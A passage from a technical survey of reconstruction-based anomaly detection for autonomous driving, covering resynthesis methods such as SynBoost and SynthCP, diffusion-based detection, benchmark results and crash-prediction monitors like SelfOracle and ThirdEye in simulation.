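The first term pulls the output towards the original, and the second pushes it away from the altered version. If the two versions are 2 units apart and α = 1, a network that copies the altered input has a loss of 2 + 2 = 4, and one that returns the original has a loss of zero. Training also includes reconstructing unaltered inputs. A second stage freezes the network and trains another autoencoder on its codes with the same loss, to remove any alterations the first stage still reproduces.

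On the digits 4, 5 and 7, the new loss raised the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.897, a smaller gain than widening the code had given. The second stage raised it to 0.909. The full method, which also hides parts of the input and limits how many numbers in the code are active, reached 0.929. The second stage was particularly useful for the digit 1, which the first stage had rebuilt with a small error.

The gain was much larger for degraded photographs. Yamaç and colleagues trained on high-quality images, using artificial blur, sensor noise, resampling and compression as the alterations. Over 16 tests, the average AUROC rose from 0.504 for a plain autoencoder to 0.929 with the new loss and 0.941 with the second stage. For rain, which was not among the training alterations, the AUROC rose from 0.440 to 0.946 and 0.958. None of these tests used driving data.

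However, the new loss made reconstructions of clean images less accurate. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure that falls by 10 decibels when the squared error grows tenfold, dropped from 63.0 to 43.4 decibels, or roughly 90 times the squared error. The larger error need not cause false alarms if it affects all nominal images alike, because engineers set the threshold on the new scores. It would cause them if the network treated rare nominal details, such as a patch of repaired asphalt, as alterations and removed them. Yamaç and colleagues report no false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold for the photographs, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

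Their mathematical guarantee covers only alterations close to those used in training. A network that has learned to remove blur and noise may still reproduce a fallen ladder. To prevent this by training on artificial objects, those objects would have to resemble real obstacles closely enough.

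## Rebuilding the frame from predicted labels or a learned image prior, since 2019

An autoencoder can copy an unfamiliar object because its code describes how the object looks. Resynthesis replaces this code with a map of familiar categories. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to one of a fixed set of classes, such as road, car or vegetation, and a generator produces a new image from these labels alone. If there is no class for sofas, the network has to label a sofa in the road as something else. If it labels the sofa as road, the generator produces bare road where the sofa stands, and the new image differs from the camera frame there.

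The labels also leave out colour, texture and lighting, so a red car may be rebuilt as a blue one. As Bogdoll and colleagues note, an ordinary reconstruction error would be high over the whole image and carry little information. The method needs a comparison that is sensitive to changes in meaning but not to changes in appearance. It also needs training images with a class label for every pixel. Most researchers used Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes from European cities.

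### Training a comparison network with swapped labels

Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, turned to labels because autoencoders tended to return a lower-quality version of the input, whatever it showed. Their system processes a frame in three steps:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel.
2. A generator, pix2pixHD, paints an image of 1,024 by 512 pixels from the labels. It learned to do this from pairs of label maps and photographs in Cityscapes.
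3. A discrepancy network receives the photograph, the painted image and the labels, and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

Lis and colleagues trained the discrepancy network without real anomalies. They took the correct label map of a Cityscapes image and gave some randomly chosen objects the label of another class. The generator produced an image from the altered map, and the network had to mark the pixels of the relabelled objects. Everywhere else, the generated image differed from the original only in appearance and the correct output was "no anomaly", so the network learned to ignore such differences.

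They tested it on Lost and Found, which shows small items such as cargo and toys left on the street, and on Road Anomaly, their own set of 60 online images of animals, rocks, lost tyres and similar objects. It outperformed two measures of segmentation uncertainty and an autoencoder for small patches of road. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) lists its pixel-level AUROC as 0.82 on Lost and Found and 0.83 on Road Anomaly. The Lost and Found figure is 0.93 when only the road area is counted.

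The painted image contributed little to this result. In the supplement to *Detecting the Unexpected* (2019), a version that compared the photograph with the labels alone scored 0.79 on Lost and Found, while the full network scored 0.82. Training with real anomalies raised the full network's score to 0.94. The same design could therefore detect anomalies much better, and the swapped labels were probably a poor substitute for real ones.

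A similar system did much worse. Haldimann, Blum and colleagues (2019), in *This is not what I imagined*, trained a comparison network on sets of three image patches: a photograph, its painted version, and a painted patch from another scene with different classes. They tested it on 100 images containing boats or snow, which have no class in Cityscapes. The best version had an AUROC of 0.55, against 0.73 for the entropy of the softmax output, a simple measure of the segmentation network's uncertainty. The test also counted ordinary labelling mistakes as positives, which helped the entropy score. But the comparison network had not learned to ignore appearance, and even slight brightness differences triggered detections.

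### Comparing features instead of images

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, avoided training a comparison network for anomalies. Their system, SynthCP, runs the segmentation network a second time, on the painted image x̂, and compares the features f that its last layer computes at each pixel:

score = 1 − f(x) · f(x̂) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x̂)‖)

The score is 0 if the two feature vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Rausch and colleagues' semantic error compared the final classes of the original and the rebuilt image. Comparing classes would rarely work here, because the generator draws whatever class the network has assigned, so the second pass would normally return the same class, though the features can still differ.

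Xia and colleagues used StreetHazards, a synthetic set of street scenes whose test images contain 250 types of unfamiliar object. Besides AUROC, they report average precision, which is precision averaged over all true positive rates. This measure depends on how rare anomalous pixels are, because a random score has an average precision equal to their share of all pixels. In the false positive column, anomalous pixels are the positives.

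| Score on StreetHazards | AUROC | Average precision | False positive rate at 95% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, pixel difference | 0.661 | 2.2% | 91.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.877 | 6.6% | 33.7% |
| SynthCP without filter | 0.819 | 8.1% | 46.0% |
| SynthCP with filter | 0.885 | 9.3% | 28.4% |

The filter deals with generator artefacts, which make a familiar object look different in the generated image than in the photograph. Where the segmentation network's confidence exceeds 0.999, SynthCP discards the feature distance and uses one minus the confidence, which is almost zero. Without the filter, SynthCP has a lower AUROC than softmax confidence alone, so much of the final result depends on the network's confidence, which requires no generator. The filter also suppresses the score of any unfamiliar object that the network labels with confidence above 0.999, and such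 overconfidence was one of the reasons for building separate monitors.

### Adding uncertainty and real outliers

Di Biase and colleagues argue that a segmentation network can mislabel an unfamiliar object in three ways, and that swapped labels cover only the first. The network may give the whole object one wrong class, as when it labels a bird as a person. It may split the object among several classes, as when it labels a dog as part person, part vegetation and part terrain. Or it may merge the object with the background, as when it labels boxes as street. Split labels are a particular problem for resynthesis because the generator cannot produce anything sensible from them, which makes the comparison harder. But the segmentation network is usually uncertain about such labels, so its uncertainty can help detect the object.

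Their system, SynBoost, adds three maps to the comparison network's inputs. The first holds the softmax entropy, and the second holds one minus the gap between the two highest class probabilities. The second map contains 0.9 where those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, and 0.03 where they are 0.98 and 0.01. The third map measures how far the photograph and the painting differ in the features of a pretrained image network. SynBoost then averages the comparison network's output with the same three maps.

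Di Biase and colleagues also changed the training data by adding examples of anomalies. For these they used the regions that Cityscapes labels "void", which contain objects that belong to none of its classes. They acknowledge that their method therefore loses the advantage of not needing out-of-distribution data. Void regions occur in ordinary driving recordings, so developers don't have to stage anomalies, but someone has to label the regions.

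On Fishyscapes, a public benchmark with hidden test images, SynBoost reached an average precision of 43.2% on real images from Lost and Found, with a false positive rate of 15.8% at a 95% true positive rate. Di Biase's group also rebuilt Lis and colleagues' method with newer segmentation and generator networks, and that version had an average precision of 5.7% and a false positive rate of 48.1%. It had an AUROC of 0.93 in the group's own tests on Lost and Found, another case in which AUROC overstates how well a detector finds rare events.

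The next table shows where the improvement came from, as measured on the benchmark's public validation images from Lost and Found. Each figure is the average of five training runs.

| Version | Average precision | False positive rate at 95% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lis and colleagues' method, rebuilt | 6% | 48% |
| New comparison network alone | 15% | 63% |
| Void regions added to training | 39% | 64% |
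| Uncertainty maps added as inputs | 58% | 66% |
| Output averaged with the maps | 55% | 40% |

Void regions and uncertainty maps account for most of the gain in average precision. The false positive rate fell below the older method's only after the averaging. Di Biase and colleagues attribute this to the comparison network's overconfidence. They chose the averaging weights by grid search.

### Bad paintings, wrong labels and odd-looking familiar objects

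All these methods depend on the quality of the segmentation network and the generator. Di Biase and colleagues replaced both with lighter networks, which cut the running time from 1.5 to 0.18 seconds per image but also lowered average precision. It fell from 55% to 36% on the Lost and Found validation images and from 62% to 33% on Fishyscapes Static, a set of Cityscapes images with objects pasted in.

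A segmentation mistake on a familiar object can produce the same signal as a novel object. In one of Lis and colleagues' examples, a segmentation network failed to label some of the people in a scene, and the discrepancy network marked them. The marks disappeared when a better segmentation network labelled the people correctly. These marks were false alarms for novelty, but they would still be useful in a driving system because they show that the label map is missing pedestrians. Resynthesis thus restores some of the link between score and task that Pomerleau had in ALVINN.

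The discrepancy network can also flag familiar objects that look unusual. Lis and colleagues show a fence and a dark sky that it marked because they looked unlike the fences and skies in Cityscapes. Whether the dark sky counts as a false alarm again depends on the monitor's purpose.

These methods mainly miss unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class. Lis and colleagues' network missed animals that the segmentation network had labelled as people, and a load of hay that it had labelled as vegetation. They point out that the obstacle is still in the label map under the wrong class, so the vehicle still registers it. Whether the vehicle responds properly depends on how its planner treats that class.

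### Discrete codes and a model of which codes belong together

Labels restrict the generator to familiar classes, but people have to annotate the training frames. A discrete-code detector instead learns a codebook of, say, 512 vectors from unlabelled nominal frames. Its encoder divides each frame into a grid, computes a vector for each cell and replaces it with the nearest codebook entry. The result is a grid of codebook indices, similar to a label map but with finer distinctions and no named classes.

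A codebook alone would not stop the decoder from assembling a sofa out of familiar edges and surfaces. A second network therefore learns which codes occur together. It is autoregressive, meaning that it goes through the grid in a fixed order and gives each code a probability based on the codes before it. The score of the frame is the sum

−log p(c) = −Σ log p(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the grid has 512 cells and a typical code has a probability of 1/4, which adds 2 bits to the frame's score. An ordinary frame then scores 1,024 bits. If an unfamiliar object occupies six cells and each of its codes has a probability of 1/1,024, those cells add 10 bits each instead of 2, and the total rises by 48 bits, or less than 5%. Summing only the cells above 8 bits gives 60 bits for this frame and zero for the ordinary one.

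The monitor can also use the same probabilities to restore the frame. It replaces each improbable code with a random draw from the autoregressive model's distribution, decodes the corrected grid and compares the result with the original frame. Resampling leaves the probable codes alone, so ordinary areas lose less detail than with MemAE, which rebuilds every part of the frame from stored codes.

Fog and darkness can raise the likelihood the model assigns, as they can with other generative models, and the monitor may then find nothing to replace. Unfamiliar objects can also be missed because the model predicts the grid cells in order. Once it has passed an object's edge, it predicts the interior from codes that already belong to the object, so it may assign the interior a high likelihood. Drawing the replacements in sequence reduces this problem because each later cell then depends on corrected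 codes.

### Diffusion and the choice of noise level

A diffusion model destroys part of the input with noise and then restores it. Training adds Gaussian noise to nominal data in many small steps. After step t the data are

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. A network learns to predict ε from x_t. To use the model as a detector, engineers add noise up to a chosen step, let the network remove it again step by step, and measure how far the result is from the input.

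A simple case shows how the choice of step affects the reconstruction. Suppose a feature of the nominal data follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v, and the network has learned this distribution exactly. The ratio of noise to signal is r = (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t. Averaged over the noise, the best estimate of the feature's original value is v / (v + r) times that value. The table compares a feature that varies widely in ordinary driving, such as the position of the road edge, with one that hardly varies, where a large value means something new.

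| Noise ratio r | Kept if v = 10 | Kept if v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.1% |

If the model adds only a little noise to a frame before restoring it, the result is faithful, but the novel part survives and its error is small. Adding a lot of noise removes the novel part, but the model must then also generate the road edge, so ordinary frames get large errors too. Separating novel frames from ordinary ones therefore requires an intermediate amount of noise, but no single amount works for real scenes because large shapes survive more noise than fine details do.

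Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024) judged driving images too large for applying diffusion directly to pixels. Their detector, DOoD, presented in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, instead adds noise to the features of a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. These features consist of one vector for each small patch of the image. They first tried the usual denoising network, a U-Net, which processes neighbouring patches together. It gave correct scores at the edges of unfamiliar objects but low ones inside, because it could use neighbouring patches to restore features absent from its training data. A smaller network that restores each vector separately raised average precision on Road Anomaly from 67% to 85%.

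Galesso and colleagues then compared three scores. One is the reconstruction error after full restoration. Another is the squared difference between the added noise ε and the network's prediction ε̂. The third, which DOoD uses, looks only at the directions of the two:

score = −(ε̂ · ε) / (‖ε̂‖ ‖ε‖)

It is −1 if the network predicts the direction of the noise perfectly and 0 if the prediction is at right angles to the noise. The figures are average precision at the smallest noise level and at the best one.

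| Score | Road Anomaly, smallest | Road Anomaly, best | Fishyscapes Static, smallest | Fishyscapes Static, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 52.5% | 84.6% | 58.7% | 71.1% |
| Squared noise difference | 78.9% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Noise direction | 86.7% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 76.5% |

Reconstruction error was the weakest score in every column and by far the most sensitive to the noise level. Galesso and colleagues needed images with marked anomalies to find its best setting. The direction score needed no such search because it worked best with the smallest amount of noise. It also takes only one pass through the network, whereas restoration takes one pass per step. DOoD therefore keeps the diffusion model but drops reconstruction.

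### Standing on public benchmarks

DOoD's final version combines the direction scores of 25 noise levels with the segmentation network's own uncertainty. Galesso and colleagues compared it with the non-generative detectors RbA and cDNP. RbA uses a segmentation network that can reject a region as belonging to none of its classes, and cDNP measures the distance from each patch's features to the nearest features in the training images. The comparison used the Fishyscapes validation sets on which Di Biase and colleagues had tested SynBoost. Each cell gives average precision, then the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate.

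| Detector | Outliers in training | Lost and Found | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lis and colleagues' method, rebuilt | No | 5.7%, 47.7% | 8.0%, 62.7% |
| SynBoost | Yes | 55.1%, 39.6% | 61.5%, 25.6% |
| RbA | No | 61.0%, 10.6% | 59.1%, 17.7% |
| RbA with outliers | Yes | 70.8%, 6.3% | 75.5%, 3.5% |
| cDNP | No | 66.2%, 27.8% | 63.1%, 19.3% |
| DOoD | No | 64.4%, 27.7% | 79.3%, 6.5% |

By 2024, detectors without a generator had overtaken resynthesis on Lost and Found, even when they were trained without outliers and SynBoost was trained with them. Better segmentation networks may explain part of the lead. The change had begun soon after SynBoost appeared. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021), which trains the segmentation network to abstain on anomalous pixels, already claimed the best results on Fishyscapes. In a 2022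 survey, Bogdoll and colleagues put NFlowJS in the lead. That method uses a generator only to produce artificial anomalies for training.

No detector leads on every benchmark or by every metric. JSRNet, which rebuilds only the road surface, reaches an average precision of 94.4% on Road Anomaly but 33.6% on the anomaly images of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark that counts any previously unseen object as an anomaly. The method in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) ranked first on that benchmark by three metrics, but fourth and sixth by the other two.

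The datasets also have weaknesses. Di Biase and colleagues left Road Anomaly out of their main tests because its 60 images are too few and are labelled inconsistently. A rock in the middle of the road counts as an anomaly, while a similar rock at the roadside does not. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises the established benchmarks for lacking varied weather and complex driving scenes. High scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice fog or keep working in it.

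### From a pixel map to one frame score

The benchmark scores above all measure pixel-level detection, but a monitor has to decide whether to raise an alarm for the whole frame. It could average the map, count the pixels above a limit, or find the largest connected group of them. Whichever rule engineers choose, they can set the alarm threshold using nominal frames, as with any other score.

A method that detects unfamiliar pixels well can still give a poor score for the whole frame. At a true positive rate of 95%, SynBoost has a false positive rate of 15.8%, which amounts to about 83,000 ordinary pixels in an image of 1,024 by 512. An unfamiliar object of 40 by 40 pixels adds only about 1,500 flagged pixels, which the normal variation between frames could easily hide. It would help to use a stricter pixel threshold, look for compact groups of flagged pixels, or count only pixels on the road,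 as detectors that erase and repaint patches of road do. But a vehicle has to find the road with its own segmentation network, which may assign the object's pixels to another class and so exclude them from the count.

A monitor can also compare the photograph and the painting as wholes, without a pixel map. Lis and colleagues did this to detect adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that make the segmentation network fail completely. They measured the distance between the two images' edge patterns and trained a simple classifier on that number. On Cityscapes, the classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every attack. The attacks corrupted the labels of the whole scene, so the painting looked nothing like the photograph, and the classifier had examples of attacks to learn from. A single unfamiliar object does not corrupt the whole scene's labels, and a classifier would have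 no examples of it to learn from.

Fog and darkness affect the whole scene, but a comparison network that has learned to ignore appearance should also ignore a light haze and respond only when the haze causes wrong labels. This suits a monitor for perception errors better than one for novelty. However, SynBoost made frequent errors in scenes unlike the urban scenes it was trained on, which suggests that large changes still raise its score.

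Xia and colleagues trained a network to predict such labelling errors for the whole image. It receives the photograph, the painting and the labels, and estimates the intersection over union (IoU) for each class. The IoU is the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true areas, divided by the number in either. If a car covers 100 pixels and the labelling network marks 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80 / 120 = 0.67. A system could raise an alarm when the estimated IoU for road or people falls below a limit.

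To obtain realistic errors for training, Xia and colleagues divided the Cityscapes training images into four parts and labelled each part with a segmentation network trained on the other three. For one segmentation network, the estimates on the validation images differed from the true IoU by 11.6 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.65 with it. Without the painted image, the average difference was 13.3 points and the correlation was 0.58. An earlier alarm based on a VAE had a correlation of only 0.22, which they attribute to small objects missing from its reconstructions. The validation images show the same kind of street scene as the training images, so these figures measure how well the network predicts ordinary labelling mistakes. The estimates could be much less accurate in fog or at night.

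## Predicting crashes from reconstruction error in simulation, since 2019

A labelling mistake matters on the road only if it makes the car drive badly. Stocco and colleagues tried to predict bad driving directly with SelfOracle, a reconstruction monitor designed to raise an alarm several seconds before a misbehaviour.

### Five reconstructors and one threshold

SelfOracle can use any model that outputs a version of the current frame, and Stocco and colleagues tried five:

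- a simple autoencoder with one hidden layer
- a deep autoencoder with five fully connected layers
- a convolutional autoencoder, which alternates small filters with layers that shrink the image
- a VAE
- an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts the current frame from the frames before it

SelfOracle averages the mean squared error over the last k frames, and any k from 4 to 15 gave similar results.

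Stocco and colleagues set the threshold using a Gamma distribution fitted to the recorded errors, rather than the errors themselves, because large errors are rare in nominal driving. If no recorded error exceeds a candidate threshold, counting gives a false-alarm rate of zero, which is too optimistic. The fitted distribution extends beyond the largest recorded error, so it gives a rate above zero.

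The Gamma distribution covers positive numbers and has two parameters, a shape α and a rate β. For one VAE the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, so the mean error is α / β = 0.038 and the standard deviation is √α / β = 0.0099. The 95% quantile is about 0.056 and the 99% quantile about 0.065. With a target of 1% false alarms, the alarm therefore sounds when the averaged error exceeds about 0.065, which is 1.7 times its nominal mean.

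Stocco and colleagues justify the Gamma distribution by assuming that each pixel's error follows a Gaussian with its own variance. But if tens of thousands of pixel errors were independent, their average would barely change from frame to frame, and here its standard deviation is 26% of its mean. Pixel errors evidently rise and fall together, so the performance of the resulting thresholds is a better argument for the Gamma distribution. With a 5% target, the VAE raised false alarms in 4.6% of nominal windows. With a 1% target, it did so in only 0.2%, so the stricter threshold was higher than it needed to be.

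### Seventy-two simulated drives

The test used the Udacity simulator, in which a car follows a closed track with no other traffic. Stocco and colleagues drove ten laps on each of three tracks in sunshine, at up to 30 miles per hour, and recorded 124,638 training images. Three steering networks learned from these images. DAVE-2 and Epoch steer from single images, while Chauffeur also uses the preceding 100 frames. All three could complete several laps in sunshine without a misbehaviour.

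Each network then drove two laps of each track under eight conditions, for a total of 72 runs. One condition was the familiar sunshine. The others were a day and night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day and night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The light and weather varied continuously between their mildest and most severe settings in a 60-second cycle. When the car crashed or left the road, the simulator put it back on the track further along.

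Stocco and colleagues labelled the recordings by their position relative to each misbehaviour. The camera recorded 10 to 13 frames a second.

| Frames | Approximate time | Effect of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 51 before the misbehaviour | 3 seconds | True positive |
| 50 to 1 before | 4 seconds | Ignored, because it leaves too little time to react |
| 1 to 60 after | 5 seconds | Ignored, because the car is recovering |
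| Any other group of 30 | 3 seconds | False positive |

An alarm that first sounds three seconds before a crash therefore counts as a miss, and one that sounds ten seconds before counts as a false alarm. The runs contained 765 misbehaviours but only 526 windows of the first kind, presumably because many misbehaviours followed too soon after an earlier one.

### What the alarm caught

The table combines results for the three steering networks, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The baseline, DeepRoad, is other researchers' earlier method for rejecting unsuitable camera images.

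| Monitor | AUROC | True positive rate | False positives, changed conditions | False positives, nominal | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 30% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 30% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 32% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 19% |
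| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 12% |

The VAE detected 405 of the 526 dangerous windows. With the 1% threshold, it detected 294, or 56%, and its false positive rate in changed conditions fell to 5.2%. The simple autoencoder did almost as well as the VAE, so the probabilistic code added little here.

The LSTM and the convolutional autoencoder ranked the windows fairly well but caught fewer than a tenth of the dangerous ones. The LSTM's threshold was clearly too high, because the model raised no false alarms in nominal driving when the target was 5%. Engineers could notice this on held-out nominal frames and lower the threshold, but the table doesn't show how many more misbehaviours the LSTM would then catch.

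That remedy would help the convolutional autoencoder less, since it did raise alarms in 2.2% of the nominal, sunny windows. It raised them in only 0.5% of the safe windows in changed conditions. Some of the fog or darkness may have lowered its error, because plain scenes can be easy to reconstruct even when they are unfamiliar.

DeepRoad compares each image with stored training images, using features from a network trained to classify photographs. No public version existed, so Stocco and colleagues wrote their own, which caught fewer than half as many misbehaviours as the VAE at a similar false positive rate. Their version used 3,000 training images, five times as many as the original but still a small sample of the recordings, so the comparison is weaker evidence against stored-image methods in general.

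The VAE's precision also depended on which network was steering. It was about a third with DAVE-2 and Epoch but 20% with Chauffeur, which had far fewer misbehaviours. A monitor that receives only the images cannot account for one network driving better in rain than another.

### Half the safe driving under alarm

The false positive rate of 11.9% also depends on a counting rule. Stocco and colleagues assume that the first alarm starts a recovery procedure, such as handing control to a person, so they leave windows out of the count if they contain further false alarms that follow without a break.

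The size of this effect can be calculated from the published counts. At the 1% setting, the convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms in changed conditions, so the rule removed nothing and the count of 16,242 covers all the safe windows. At the 5% setting, the VAE's count includes only 8,649 safe windows, of which 1,027 were false positives. The rule must have removed the other 7,593 because a false alarm was continuing. The VAE therefore signalled danger in 8,620 of the 16,242 safe windows, or 53%, compared with 77% of the windows before a misbehaviour.

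The rule is reasonable if the car does stop or hand over at the first alarm, but the uncorrected figure better shows what the VAE detected. It detected weather unlike the training weather, which was present for much of the drive, but was much worse at distinguishing the dangerous part of that weather from the harmless part.

### Danger that grew with the weather

SelfOracle's results hardly worsened when Stocco and colleagues asked for earlier warnings, up to six seconds before the misbehaviour. This surprised them, and they advise caution because the simulator was designed to make the anomalies grow smoothly. On a 60-second cycle, the weather changes by at most about a fifth of its range in six seconds, so frames from six seconds before a crash look much like those from just before it. A monitor that measures only the weather will therefore seem to predict the crash.

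In a technical report, Stocco and colleagues give an example of novelty and danger rising together. On one track, the VAE's reconstruction error was 0.0137 in sunshine, 0.0267 in light rain and 0.0588 in heavy rain at night, against a threshold of 0.025. DAVE-2 stopped following the centre of the road in the light rain and left the road in the heavy rain.

Stocco and colleagues deliberately made the weather change gradually, because they thought the city scenes in Henriksson and colleagues' test were too different from the highway scenes used in training. Gradual change makes novelty detection harder and the test more realistic, but it makes crashes easier to predict, because worsening weather raises both the novelty score and the risk of a crash. The test includes no sudden dangers, such as a car pulling out on a clear day, and no strange but harmless scenes that last long enough to measure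 the harm from false alarms.

### Retraining after harmless changes

If a vehicle regularly drives safely in light rain, its monitor should stop treating light rain as novel. *Confidence-driven weighted retraining for predicting safety-critical failures in autonomous driving systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2022) proposes updating the monitor with data from the vehicle's own drives. The method records how the vehicle behaves, selects suitable frames, and weights them by reconstruction error during retraining. Stocco and Tonella applied it to an existing misbehaviour predictor in the Udacity simulator and report far fewer false positives, while the predictor could still warn several seconds before a failure.

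Retraining of this kind redefines nominal data as whatever the vehicle has recently driven through without crashing, so the choice of frames is critical. If the vehicle gets through dense fog by luck and those frames enter the training set, the monitor may not raise an alarm the next time. Retraining also changes only what counts as familiar, so the monitor still could not recognise a dangerous situation in familiar weather.

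### Scores that use the driving network

A reconstruction error gives a strange cloud as much weight as a strange lane marking of the same size. Chen, Yoon and Shao, in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2020), tried to limit the score to what matters for steering. For each frame they compute a saliency map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the steering angle. A second network receives this map and ten numbers from inside the driving network, then estimates the steering error

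n(x) = |y − p(x)|

where p(x) is the predicted angle and y the angle that a person would choose. In training, y comes from the recording. The second network also learns from attacked images, in which an attacker has shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the steering error. In one example, a shift too small to see changed the predicted angle from 0 to 26 degrees.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with a plain autoencoder and a VAE, but not with SelfOracle. The reconstruction errors of attacked and ordinary images overlapped heavily, while their method's estimates of steering error separated the two groups. This comparison favours their method, because its training included the same kind of attack. A fairer test used brightened images, which none of the methods had been trained on. As brightness increased, the driving network's predictions got worse and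 the estimated error rose, but the reconstruction errors gave no useful warning.

Chen and colleagues also recorded images from a physical model car on an indoor track. An autoencoder trained on real streets reconstructed this plainer scenery with less error than its own training images, so no threshold on high errors could have flagged it. McAllister and colleagues had also found, in tests on a model car, that a VAE's likelihood predicted crashes poorly. Tests on physical model cars thus support SelfOracle's approach less than the simulator tests do, although neither group tested SelfOracle itself, and Chen and colleagues measured novelty and steering errors, not crashes.

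Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, in *ThirdEye* (2022), used similar maps, which they call attention maps, to predict misbehaviours by DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. They turn the map h_t of frame t into a score in one of three ways:

- the average of all its values
- the average of h_t − h_{t−1}, the change since the previous frame
- the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on maps from nominal driving

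The threshold again comes from a Gamma distribution. As written, the second formula equals the change in the first score, because increases and decreases cancel in the average. If the network's attention moved from the road to the sky but its total stayed the same, the second score would be zero.

ThirdEye needs access to the driving network, whichever score it uses. That access could let it detect a fault in the network when the images look normal, which SelfOracle was not designed to do.

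### Disagreement between steering networks

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle and ThirdEye with two ways of measuring the steering network's uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times on the same image, each time with a random set of its units switched off. A deep ensemble runs several networks that started training from different random weights. Both methods score uncertainty as the variance of the predicted steering angles.

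The comparison used Udacity recordings with 265 failures in three groups. One came from darkness and severe weather, and another from milder rain, fog and snow. In the last group the weather was sunny, but the researchers had deliberately introduced faults into the driving network. The summary measure is

F₃ = 10 · P · R / (9 · P + R)

where P is precision and R is the true positive rate. It gives far more weight to missed failures than to false alarms. The table averages the results for warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

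| Monitor | Severe conditions | Milder weather | Faulty networks | Average F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 92% | 76% | 57% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 66% | 47% | 84% | 66% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 71% | 67% | 90% | 76% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 87% | 89% | 93% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 90% | 93% | 94% |

SelfOracle, here a VAE with a two-number code, did better than the five-network ensemble in severe conditions. It was weakest in familiar weather. With faulty networks, it detected 82% of the failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. A plausible reason is that a car leaving its lane produces unusual images only once the mistake is under way.

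The ensembles detected much earlier signs in the same recordings. Grewal and colleagues used recordings from previous work and trained new networks for the ensembles, so the ensembles apparently had no access to the faulty network's internal state. If so, their advantage came from the images. An autoencoder may easily rebuild a slightly unusual view of the road that still makes steering networks disagree. McAllister and colleagues' collision predictors had outperformed their VAE in the same way.

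The size of the lead is less certain. Grewal and colleagues tested many ensembles and thresholds and reported the best result on the same recordings they used to choose it, although they also chose the best threshold for SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Their account of the false alarms is also inconsistent. They say in describing the method that they counted false alarms in nominal runs, but in discussing the results that they measured precision in anomalous conditions. If they used only nominal runs, alarms in harmless rain did not lower the reported precision, and precision on a mixed drive would be lower.

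An ensemble can also replace the single steering network, and the version with five networks took less computing time than SelfOracle. However, the developers must be able to retrain the driving network several times. SelfOracle needs only the training images, so it remains an option for a driving system that its users cannot change.

### Steering by the reconstruction error

In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) used reconstruction error to choose what the car should do after an alarm. They assumed that actions which make the view more familiar also make the car safer. Braking slows the rise of the error as an obstacle approaches, and turning away removes the obstacle from the image.

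Their monitor is a VAE trained on an hour of driving through an empty town in CARLA. It fits a quadratic curve to the last 15 errors and extends the curve seven frames ahead. If at least the last three predicted errors exceed the threshold, the emergency response takes over for 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds:

1. The car applies a combination of steering and braking or acceleration.
2. The monitor measures how fast the reconstruction error is now rising.
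3. A statistical model, refitted after each frame, estimates how the rise depends on the action, with more weight on recent frames.
4. The car applies the next action, chosen for a low predicted rise. In the first few frames, the method also favours actions whose effect is still uncertain.

Maguire and colleagues placed an unfamiliar stationary object, such as a parked car, a vending machine or a rubbish container, in the car's path. At 20 km/h the method avoided an average of 71% of collisions across nine scenes, compared with 24% for random actions and none for a car that carried on as before. At 30 km/h it avoided 69%, compared with 25% for random actions. The researchers triggered these 30 km/h responses by hand, so the faster runs don't test the alarm.

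The evaluation did not compare the method with SelfOracle or with braking hard. On average, the monitor raised the alarm about 8 metres from the object. A car braking at 7 m/s², an ordinary value for a dry road, stops from 20 km/h in a little over 2 metres and from 30 km/h in about 5 metres. Full braking might therefore have avoided most of these collisions without any search for the best action. At higher speeds, an alarm at 8 metres would come too late for either method.

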